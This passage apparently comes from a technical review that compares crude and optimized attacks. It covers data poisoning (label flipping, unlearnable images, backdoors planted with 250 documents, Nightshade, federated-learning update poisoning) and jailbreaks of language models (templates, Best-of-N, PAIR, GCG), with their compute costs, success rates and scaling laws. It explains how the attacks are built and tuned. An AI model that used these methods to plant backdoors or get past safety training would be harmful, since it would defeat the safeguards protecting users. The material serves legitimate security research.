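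El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found that access to more examples often helps an attacker more than the ability to flip a larger share of the accessible ones. Suppose an attacker may flip 5% of all labels. An attacker with access to half of the data can choose the most harmful tenth of it to flip, while one with access to only a tenth has to flip half of it, including many labels that do little harm. An attacker who flips labels at random would gain nothing from the wider choice.

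### Unlearnable data

People who post photos online may not want companies to train models on those photos. They can alter each photo so slightly that nobody notices, yet a model trained on the altered photos does badly on ordinary ones. Researchers call the altered photos unlearnable examples. Here the owner of the photos is the poisoner, and the company is the target.

Researchers had developed several ways to compute the alterations. Some approximated the two-level problem, some made the pictures so easy to fit that a network had nothing left to learn, and some reused the small changes that fool a trained classifier. To find out why such different objectives all worked, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, gave each alteration the label of its picture and trained a linear classifier on the alterations alone. It fitted four of five kinds of alteration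 perfectly and the fifth with 91.5% accuracy. On the original pictures, the same kind of classifier reached 49.9%.

So the compute-heavy optimizers had all produced much the same thing, a faint pattern for each class that even the simplest model can detect. A network trained on these pictures learns the pattern rather than what the pictures show. Ordinary pictures lack the pattern, so the network does little better than guessing on them.

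Yu and colleagues reasoned that any easily separated patterns should work, so they made some without optimization. They gave every class a random point in space and scattered random vectors around it, one for each picture in the class. They enlarged each number in a vector into a square patch, scaled down the values until the pattern was barely visible, and added it to the picture. Training usually crops and flips pictures at random, and the patterns didn't survive this without the patches. Generating the patterns requires neither the pictures themselves nor a model.

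A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with these patterns classified 13.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 94.7% for one trained on unaltered pictures. Random guessing would get 10% right. Five of six optimized attacks reduced accuracy less, to between 19.9% and 56.7%, and the sixth reduced it to 6.3%. The synthetic patterns took under three seconds to make on an ordinary processor. Two of the optimized attacks that Yu and colleagues timed, including the strongest, took about an hour on a GPU for CIFAR-10 and over seven hours for a 100-class portion of ImageNet.

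This is the best case for crude poison because Yu and colleagues also explain why it works. Optimization helped researchers discover the pattern, but attackers can use such a pattern without repeating the optimization.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) applied the idea in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. Their method, PIL, computes alterations using only a linear classifier. They also tested what happens when the company processes the pictures before training. The table gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model on ordinary pictures, so lower accuracy means better protection for the owner.

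| Method | Time to alter the dataset | Standard training | Pictures turned gray | JPEG compression, quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | none | 91.5% | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| Synthetic patterns (Yu and colleagues) | 2.5 seconds | 23.9% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| PIL | 41 seconds | 12.9% | 17.0% | 50.9% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 28 minutes | 24.8% | 89.2% | 55.1% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 7.4 hours | 8.9% | 9.6% | 83.1% |
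| Robust error-minimizing noise | 15.1 hours | 23.2% | 69.4% | 82.9% |

The time a method takes is a poor guide to how well it protects. The synthetic patterns held up best when the pictures were compressed but were nearly useless when they were converted to grayscale. Self-ensemble protection, which uses a deep network and took over seven hours, did the reverse. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the synthetic patterns were limited in total size and the other methods in the table were limited per pixel. A company willing to pay for adversarial training can also undo most of PIL's effect. With a suitable setting, adversarial training reached 83.4% accuracy on pictures protected by PIL, compared with 86.4% on unaltered pictures.

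A more serious limit of both the heuristic and the optimized methods is that they require altering nearly the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues altered 80% of the training pictures, and the model reached 86.3% accuracy, almost exactly what it would have reached if trained on the clean 20% alone. Liu and colleagues likewise found that accuracy dropped sharply only when they altered more than about 80% of the data.

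They explain this using gradients. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean pictures, $g_u$ the gradient on altered ones, $\alpha$ the altered share and $\eta$ the step size. One training step changes the loss on clean pictures by approximately

$$-\eta\left[(1-\alpha)\,\|g_c\|^2 + \alpha\; g_c\cdot g_u\right].$$

The altered pictures would do harm only if they made $g_c\cdot g_u$ negative. Liu and colleagues found that the two gradients are nearly at right angles, so that term is about zero. The altered pictures slow learning from the clean ones by a factor of $1-\alpha$ but don't counteract it.

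This may be good enough for the owner of the pictures. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a model gained less from 45,000 altered pictures than from 5,000 additional clean ones. An owner can also protect an entire category within a much larger dataset. Yu and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people out of 10,575 in a face-recognition dataset, and the trained model recognized those 50 only 13.6% of the time, compared with over 80% for everyone else. But someone who wants to ruin a model's overall accuracy would have to control most of its training data, and an attacker with that much control has little reason to limit the effort or resources they use.

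### Backdoors from 250 documents

Poisoners usually control a tiny part of the training data, but even a small amount of crude poison can plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model acts normally the rest of the time, which makes the backdoor hard to notice.

Earlier work on language models assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. That would make large models safer, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each consisted of the beginning of an ordinary document, the trigger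 and random gibberish. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever it sees the trigger.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. Earlier work assumed that 0.1% of the training text would be poisoned, which for the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

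Souly and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents when the backdoor switched a model's output from English to German. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

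Souly and colleagues didn't test an optimized poison, so their result doesn't show that a simple one works equally well. An optimized poison might well work with fewer than 250 documents, but an attacker would gain little from using fewer, because documents are not scarce. The paper cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a widely used training dataset, which is over a thousand times the share needed to poison the largest model.

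An attacker might still want a better design to avoid detection, since a filter could plausibly catch pages of random gibberish. Souly and colleagues mention a method that uses gradients to teach a model a response to a secret prompt without either appearing in the training text, so a filter would have nothing obvious to detect.

A backdoor also has to last until the model is in use. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they mixed in the poison. They didn't test whether any of the pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that a commercial chatbot goes through. Producing gibberish or German is simple to learn, and they leave open whether more complex behaviors, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, would need more poison.

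### Nightshade and the supply of poisoned images

Poison is harder to supply when an attacker wants to change what a model has learned about an ordinary word. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed *Nightshade* to make text-to-image models produce, for example, a cat when asked for a dog. They offer it to artists and publishers as a deterrent against companies that collect images without permission. These users can't know which of their images a company will collect or when, and most of the poison may never reach a model, so each image that does should have as much effect as possible.

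Shan and colleagues began with a crude attack that pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats. On a model trained from scratch with a million images, 500 such pairs succeeded 82% of the time according to human judges, and 1,000 pairs succeeded 98% of the time. So few pairs were enough because only about 2,260 of the million images related to a typical target word, and the poison had to outweigh only those.

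Nightshade needed about 100 images. Shan and colleagues describe the reduction in images as an order of magnitude in one place and more than 80% in another, so it is roughly a factor of five to ten. Making one image takes 94 seconds on a GPU, so making a hundred takes about two and a half hours.

Nightshade seems to need fewer poisoned images largely because its images are consistent. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary, so they pull the model's parameters in slightly different directions and partly cancel out. Nightshade uses captions that focus on the target word, here "dog", and picks a single replacement concept, here cats. An image generator produces typical pictures of cats, so that all the poison pulls the same way. An optimizer then alters real pictures of dogs until the model represents them internally much as it does the generated cats. The altered pictures still look like dogs to a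 person and match their captions, whereas simple software can detect a cat labeled as a dog.

Optimizing the pictures did not by itself reduce the number needed. Shan and colleagues also adapted Glaze, an earlier tool that alters pictures by a similar kind of optimization, and it took 800 images, about as many as the crude attack. Nightshade's advantage therefore depends on what its designers chose as the optimizer's target. They didn't measure how much each choice contributed, so we don't know how well an attack with carefully selected but mislabeled pictures would have done.

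Nightshade also scales differently from the 250-document backdoor. The number of poisoned images it needs rises in proportion to the number of clean images related to the target word. A likely reason is that those clean images contradict the poison, as ordinary pictures of dogs do when the target word is "dog". A backdoor's trigger is a phrase that hardly occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't contradict the poison.

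### Compromised phones in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train a shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each trains it briefly on its own data and returns an update, which is the change in the model's parameters. The server then averages the updates. Google has used federated learning to improve word prediction on its phone keyboard.

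Data poisoning corrupts the examples on a device and lets the normal software compute the update, while model poisoning requires breaking into the device and replacing the update. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the two at levels of compromise they consider realistic, up to 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers controlled as many as 25% of devices, which would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations.

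On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the shared model's accuracy was 83.4% without an attack. Label flipping on 0.1% of devices lowered it to 81.4%. Manipulated updates from 0.01% of devices lowered it to 73.4%, so they reduced accuracy five times as much with a tenth of the devices. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with label flipping and to 82.9% with manipulated updates.

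A manipulated update does more harm than flipped labels because an attacker can set it to anything. Flipped labels can only produce updates that some set of real examples would produce. For example, if part of a model outputs the larger of two numbers, its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update directly can enter any value.

Much of model poisoning's advantage therefore comes from access to phones, which is expensive. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap phone at about $25. For an app with a billion users, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million, not counting the work of breaking into them. The attacker would then have to evade security software and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a criminal with that many compromised phones could make money more directly, such as through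 bank fraud.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning in federated learning, describes crude attacks available to attackers who can write updates, such as sending random noise or reversing the sign of an honest update. These can be very disruptive if the server averages everything it receives, but the server can largely stop them by discarding updates that look unusual. Later attacks therefore keep their updates within the normal variation among honest devices, or optimize them against the server's particular filter. In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiments on a two-layer network, well-chosen label flips did almost as much damage as one such attack, A Little Is Enough, even when the server used filters of this kind.

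Neither kind of poisoning achieved much against a defended server at realistic scale. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested several defenses, including one that simply shrinks any update exceeding a set length. They let the attacker control 1% of devices, far more than they consider plausible, and used attacks tuned to get past each defense. In most settings, the shared model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

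## Jailbreaking: which attacks succeed most often for the same computing cost

Trial and error is easy in jailbreaking because the attacker sees the result of each attempt within seconds, whereas someone poisoning training data has to wait until somebody trains a model on it. Which attack does best depends on how much computing each trial takes and how much it improves on the last. In short runs, stock templates and prompts rewritten by a second language model have usually beaten gradient search by a wide margin. Some rankings change in longer runs, and several of the most successful attacks combine a template with a search.

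### What one step of each attack costs

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Running a language model over a text takes about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

Processing text with a language model takes about $2NL$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ the number of tokens, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A trillion FLOPs is one TFLOP. Ehghaghi and colleagues use this formula to compare how much computation different jailbreaks take. In their experiments, the target's response averaged 180 to 320 tokens, the text the judge read averaged 1,800 to 2,200, and a request with a GCG suffix averaged 80 to 120. The estimates below use the middle of each range and assume that the target and the judge have 8 billion parameters each.

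A template attack needs only the target's answer to the disguised request. Generating 250 tokens takes 2 × 8 billion × 250 operations, or 4 TFLOPs. The judge then reads 2,000 tokens, which takes 32 TFLOPs. One step therefore takes 36 TFLOPs, mostly for the judge.

In Best-of-N, the attacker changes the request at random, for example by capitalizing letters or scrambling them within words, and sends up to $N$ versions, stopping if one works. Random changes take almost no computation, so a step also takes about 36 TFLOPs.

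PAIR adds a second language model, which reads the last prompt, the target's response and the judge's verdict, and writes a new prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues used an attacking model with 7 billion parameters. If it reads and writes a combined 1,000 tokens per step, it adds 14 TFLOPs, bringing the total to about 50 TFLOPs.

GCG, or greedy coordinate gradient, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of the request and improves it one token at a time. Each step has three parts:

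1. Use the gradient to estimate which replacements would help most at each position in the suffix.
2. Draw a random batch of candidates from the most promising replacements.
3. Run the model on every candidate and keep the best one.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested 128 candidates per step and counted the gradient computation as three more forward passes. A pass over 100 tokens takes 1.6 TFLOPs, so 131 passes take about 210. Generating and judging a response adds the same 36 TFLOPs as before, for a total of about 246.

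By this count, a GCG step takes about seven times as much compute as a template step. But if the attacker reads the answers instead of using a judge model, a GCG step takes 214 TFLOPs and a template step takes 4, a ratio of over 50.

### Why an agreeable opening is a poor objective

Nobody has a formula for "a useful answer to this harmful request", so GCG uses a stand-in objective. It tries to make the target likely to begin its response with an agreeable phrase, such as "Sure, here is". If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ the tokens of the phrase, GCG looks for the suffix that minimizes

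$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p\,(y_j \mid x, s, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

Attackers hope that a model that has started to agree will go on to answer. Getting the model to start agreeing is an objective that is hard to optimize with gradients, and optimizing it doesn't always get the attacker the answer they want.

The optimization is hard because text is discrete. Write each token $v$ as a list $e_v$ of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place. GCG predicts that replacing token $z$ with token $v$ lowers the loss by

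$$-\nabla_{e_z}\mathcal{L}\cdot(e_v-e_z).$$

The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny movement, but $e_v - e_z$ always has length $\sqrt{2}$, and no token lies between $e_v$ and $e_z$. GCG therefore can't shrink the step until the prediction is accurate, as an attack on images can. It has to check the predictions by trial, which takes 128 of the 131 passes in the estimate above. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the weakness of gradient attacks on language models to the discrete input.

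Second, the objective ignores everything after $y_m$. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that repeat the agreeable phrase and then refuse or continue with something irrelevant. A safety-trained model also gives the phrase a very low probability initially, so GCG may spend many steps on it when another harmful response would be easier to elicit.

Templates, Best-of-N and PAIR avoid both problems because they judge whole responses and don't rely on gradients. PAIR can also change an entire prompt at once. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared updates from the same starting state and found that rewriting prompts optimized more effectively than the optimization-based attacks. Across four kinds of attack and several model families, prompting methods also tended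 to achieve more for the same number of FLOPs.

### Ten steps of GCG, PAIR and templates

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and the random choice among eight templates on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Each attack ran for at most ten steps and stopped at its first success. The researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds. The table shows the average computation each attack used to reach a 50% success rate and its success rate after ten steps.

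| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, before further training | 59 TFLOPs, 100% | 11 TFLOPs, 100% | 9 TFLOPs, 100% |
| Tulu3-8B, after training on example answers | not reached, 31% | not reached, 42% | 52 TFLOPs, 50% |
| Tulu3-8B, after training on preferences | 521 TFLOPs, 52% | 80 TFLOPs, 75% | 41 TFLOPs, 67% |
| Tulu3-8B, after the last stage | 504 TFLOPs, 54% | 72 TFLOPs, 79% | 26 TFLOPs, 90% |
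| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 TFLOPs, 99% | 16 TFLOPs, 99% | 8 TFLOPs, 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 TFLOPs, 81% | 34 TFLOPs, 97% | 13 TFLOPs, 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 TFLOPs, 73% | 39 TFLOPs, 97% | 23 TFLOPs, 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached, 36% | 31 TFLOPs, 98% | 21 TFLOPs, 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 TFLOPs, 67% | 45 TFLOPs, 75% | 25 TFLOPs, 83% |

Templates needed the least computation to reach a 50% success rate on every model. On Tulu3-8B after its last training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, GCG needed about 20 times as much computation as templates and still succeeded less often after ten steps. PAIR sometimes ended with a higher success rate than templates, most clearly on Qwen3-4B, but it always needed more computation to reach 50%. The models ranked in nearly the same order on a second benchmark of 100 requests.

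Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest multiplied the compute needed to reach 50% success by 20 for GCG and by 2.8 for templates. Most of the GCG increase probably comes from running a model with 15 times as many parameters, rather than from better protection against the attack. The increase for templates is smaller partly because much of their compute goes to the judge, which stays the same size.

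Extra safety training also had uneven effects. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained to resist harmful requests written in natural language. It was harder to break with PAIR and slightly harder with templates, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training didn't cover the odd strings that GCG produces. A defender who tested only with templates and PAIR would have missed the increased vulnerability to GCG.

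GCG suffixes built on one model and reused on another, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 15% of the time. Running more steps on the source model hardly helped after the first few. The paper is inconsistent about the source model, with two different ones listed. In the results, it is a Qwen2.5 model with only 0.5 billion parameters, which may be a poor guide to the larger Qwen3-8B.

The main reason for caution is that GCG ran for ten steps instead of its original 500, and so tested 1,280 candidates per request instead of 256,000. The suffix started as 20 exclamation marks, and each step replaced one of them, so at least half remained at the end. Some of GCG's successes may have come just from asking the model ten times. The experiment shows that GCG is a bad choice for an attacker with little computation available, but not how well it performs over the full 500 steps.

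The absolute computation figures are also hard to reconcile with the formulas. Even at the shortest reported lengths, one judged template attempt on an 8B model should take about 32 TFLOPs, but in the table, templates reach 50% on Tulu3-8B with 26 TFLOPs. The ratio between attacks seems more reliable. On the untrained Tulu3-8B, GCG used 6.4 times as much computation as templates to reach 50%, close to the factor of seven that the formulas give for a single step.

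### The price of a full GCG run

The same formula gives the cost of GCG at its original length. With 500 steps, 512 candidates per step and three more passes for each gradient, an 8B model and 100 tokens, the search takes

$$500\times(512+3)\times 2\times(8\times10^{9})\times 100 \approx 4\times10^{17}$$

operations. A processor that sustains 100 TFLOPs per second would finish in about 70 minutes. The eleven-minute run on an H100 mentioned earlier used a faster processor and more efficient code.

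This is over 11,000 times the cost of one judged template attempt. But if the processor rents for $3 an hour, the full run costs about $3.50. An attacker who wants one particular answer can easily afford that, so the ratio alone doesn't show that cost deters people from using GCG. The ratio matters more to someone who must test hundreds of requests against every new version of a model. Running 200 requests separately would take about 230 hours and cost nearly $700.

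The same computation would also allow more than 10,000 judged attempts with Best-of-N. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that this many attempts succeeded on 94% of requests against an 8B Llama model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG, run with a benchmark's standard settings, succeeded 9 to 10% of the time on two Llama models of that size. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the targets in the GCG experiment also had a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) telling them to be safe.

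### Rankings under larger budgets

Boreiko and colleagues compared five attacks on ten open models, measuring compute in FLOPs. GCG succeeded 28% of the time on average and PAIR 13%, whereas PAIR had done better than GCG in the short runs. PAIR did especially badly on Llama models, succeeding 4% of the time on Llama-2-7B. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, which introduced PAIR, had already reported that it struggled against Llama 2 and early versions of Claude. The safe system prompt may also have lowered its success rate.

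The most successful attack by far put the request into a handwritten template and then improved a suffix by random search. Its average success rate was 89%, and it also succeeded most often for a given amount of computation. Like GCG, it tries replacement tokens and keeps those that lower a loss, but it doesn't use gradients to choose which tokens to try. This result is good evidence that optimization can help a jailbreaker, and that it helps most when it starts from a good handwritten template.

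Boreiko and colleagues also tested whether a filter for unnatural text would remove the advantage of the optimized attacks. They counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Using these counts, they rejected any prompt containing an eight-token stretch that was too improbable, with the threshold set to let through 99.9% of ordinary text. The filter blocked the usual suffixes, so they changed the attacks to use only replacements that passed it. The template with random search still succeeded 82% of the time and GCG 24%, while PAIR stayed at 13%.

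FLOPs are a poor measure for attacks on commercial models, because outsiders don't know how large those models are and the provider may ban attackers long before they run out of computation. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave eleven black-box attacks the same number of calls to the target. The requests came from HarmBench, and the five targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two open models from OpenAI, and GPT-4o. The table shows seven of the attacks.

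| Attack | Kind | Most calls allowed | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 8 templates | 8 | 24.1% |
| CipherChat | 5 templates | 5 | 88.5% |
| CodeAttack | 8 templates | 8 | 90.7% |
| Best-of-N | random variation | 100 | 81.3% |
| PAIR | rewriting | 100 | 60.8% |
| TAP | rewriting | 100 | 70.3% |
| ReNeLLM | rewriting and templates | 100 | 98.7% |

Two of the three sets of templates beat every attack except ReNeLLM, using at most eight calls. A single CodeAttack template, which hides the request in program code, succeeded 62% of the time on the smaller Llama model. But the third set did worse than anything else in the table, so a single success rate for all templates would be misleading.

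The number of calls also affects the ranking. On the smaller Llama model, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% vs. 96.0%). ReNeLLM averaged 3.9 calls to the target, but it called its own attacking model many times to produce a suitable prompt, so it is less efficient if those calls are also counted.

All the attacks that rely on a second model used one with 7 billion parameters. This kept the comparison even but probably lowered those attacks' success rates. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs, reports that more capable models make better attackers and that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. PAIR's success rate with a small attacker is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do with a strong one. A stronger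 model doesn't improve a template attack unless somebody uses the model to write a new template.

He and colleagues then combined a single rewriting of the request with random variation and code templates. The combined attack succeeded on 85% of requests with up to 20 calls to GPT-5, and it used about seven calls to the attacking model per request. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but it is much newer than most of the targets in these comparisons.

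### How Best-of-N grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues tested Best-of-N on 159 HarmBench requests and read the responses their automatic judge had flagged. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet each question once, without changes, worked 0.6% of the time. The success rate was 41% with 100 random variations and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 variations, at a cost of $9, and 89% after 10,000.

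After 500 attempts with varied text, Best-of-N had succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as sending the original request 500 times, depending on the model. But when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful version again, it worked only about 20% of the time. They conclude that the attack works mainly by making the model's behavior more variable, and that no particular change to the text has a special effect.

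Across most models, the success rate followed a simple rule:

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) \approx aN^{-b}.$$

When the success rate is near 1, the left side of the equation is close to the failure rate, so the failure rate falls as a power of $N$. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

Failures would fall exponentially, as $(1-p)^N$, if all requests were equally hard, but differences between them can produce a power law. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each request has its own chance $\theta$ of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average failure rate after $N$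 attempts is then

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx c\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to all positive numbers and $c$ is a constant. After $N$ attempts, the requests still standing are mostly those with $\theta$ below about $1/N$. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests below a small value $t$ is proportional to $t^\alpha$, which gives the power law.

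A tester can use this to predict a long attack from a short one. If an attack succeeds on a share $s_n$ of requests after $n$ attempts, the estimate for $N$ attempts is

$$s_N \approx 1-(1-s_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$ and a 60% success rate after 100 attempts, the success rate after 1,000 is estimated at $1 - 0.4 \times 10^{-0.4}$, or about 84%. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks with different values of $\alpha$ can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation succeeded less often than a language model trained to write jailbreaks when each had one attempt, but more often by the fifteenth.

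Two other groups proposed different laws in 2026. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that failures fall as a power of the number of samples when the attacker sends the plain request. When they added a strong optimized suffix to requests for a weaker model, failures fell faster, roughly as

$$C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

after $k$ samples. In their model, the exponential factor appears when even the most resistant case has some minimum chance of failing. On a stronger GPT model, the power law held even under attack.

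In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) rejects the fixed power law and explains the exponential differently. In tests on Qwen models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Making ten times as many attempts removes about a fifth of the remaining failures when the exponent is 0.1, and 99% when it is 2. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one in which extremely resistant requests are rarer, so the exponent keeps growing. When fitted to at most 100 variations, this model predicted the failure rate for up to 10,000 variations to within about 25%, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

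The exponential, in Biroli's account, comes from using a benchmark of limited size. With $P$ requests, the average failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{b=1}^{P}(1-p_b)^N,$$

and for large $N$ the hardest request dominates the sum. The curve then falls exponentially because only one request is left. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of 400 requests, the switch came later for larger subsets, as this account predicts. It would also explain why Halder and colleagues saw the exponential under a strong attack, since a suffix that makes the hardest request easier brings the switch within range of the experiment.

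Biroli's account seems the best supported so far, but the tests used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the text instead of changing letters. They also relied on automatic judges, one of which was usually wrong when it flagged a response. An older result from Hughes and colleagues also fits the account. Their forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack ended up doing well, and a rising exponent would produce that error. If the exponent does rise, a defender who extrapolates a fixed power law from a small test will underestimate how often a patient attacker succeeds.

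Best-of-N is easy to detect, at least when the attacker hasn't adapted it. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) asked a second language model several times whether each prompt was dangerous or looked like a jailbreak. In their replication, 26,946 of 795,000 random variations (3.4%) got past Llama-3-8B. The checking model blocked 99.8% of a sample of these, even when it was the same Llama model, and wrongly blocked one of 250 normal prompts. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that such a check makes Best-of-N about 500 times harder, so an attacker would need about 50,000 attempts instead of 100. This assumes that the check's mistakes are random and that nobody looks for variations that fool both models.

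### Whether better gradient searches close the gap

Several newer methods show that the original GCG used its computation inefficiently. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the total at 500 steps but split them into ten short searches of 30 steps each, then continued the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each. GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, and the search took less time. A single long search can commit early to a suffix that looks promising but that further steps don't improve.

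Xiao and colleagues also changed how the search chooses between suffixes. The standard objective averages the loss over all the requests in a training set. A request can still have a high loss after the attack has succeeded on it, so the search keeps optimizing for requests that need no more work. Xiao and colleagues gave more weight to the requests with the highest losses.

Xiu and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with one of the model's own responses as the goal of the optimization. Their attack samples responses from the target model, picks one that is harmful and relevant, and optimizes the suffix to make that response more likely. It then samples again, since the new suffix has changed which responses the model tends to give. They report success on every request against 40 open models, with an average of about 137 optimization steps. On four of these models, the best older gradient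 attacks had an average success rate of 53.2%.

That comparison probably makes the new attack look better than it is. The same kind of score is used to select the attack's target responses and to judge whether it succeeded. The attack also starts by sampling until it finds a response that is harmful enough, and some of those responses might already count as successes under Best-of-N's rules. The optimization then makes such a response easier to reproduce, which is useful to an attacker but isn't what the other methods were designed to do.

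AI systems can now find better optimizers. In *Claudini* (2026), language-model agents had existing attacks, their earlier results and a program for testing new ones under a fixed compute limit. The agents designed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Against an open safety model from OpenAI, their best attack succeeded on up to 80% of new requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with at most 50% for the older attacks. Algorithms the agents developed on unrelated models also worked for prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign.

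These results strongly suggest that some of the ties and losses in earlier comparisons came from weak optimizers. On success rate alone, the gap has nearly closed for some open models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the improved GCG succeeded 78.7% of the time, close to the 82% that Boreiko and colleagues got with a template and random search, although the tests differed.

Optimizing a new suffix for every request still takes more computation than trying templates, but the gap shrinks when one suffix is reused for many requests. Xiao and colleagues optimized a single suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200. At 100 tokens per request, the search takes roughly $2\times10^{18}$ operations. Spread over 200 requests, that is as much computation as about 250 judged template attempts per request, and every further use lowers the average. The same suffixes, optimized on Llama 2, succeeded 56.7% of the time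 on a small Gemini 2.5 model and 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 7.2% on Gemma-7B.

Xiao et al. and Xiu et al. compared their methods only with other gradient attacks. The newer searches may beat good templates on some targets with the same amount of compute, but neither group tested this.

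## Whether the ties survive fair measurement

The numbers reported so far don't prove that heuristic attacks match optimized ones, because a success rate depends on how researchers count successes as well as on the attack. Some ways of counting produce ties and wins that have little to do with attack strength. Four faults are common in jailbreaking experiments, where counting is hardest: unreliable judges, unequal numbers of attempts, repeated attempts that are really a single attempt, and success rates too close to 100% to reveal differences.

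### Judges that count the wrong thing

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response that contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each response a risk score. The third judge is Qwen3-30B, a language model that rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5. If $s$ and $c$ are these ratings, and $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the published scoring rule is

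$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. The table averages the results over the three models.

| Attack | Final candidates per request | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
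| Fiction template (DeepInception) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
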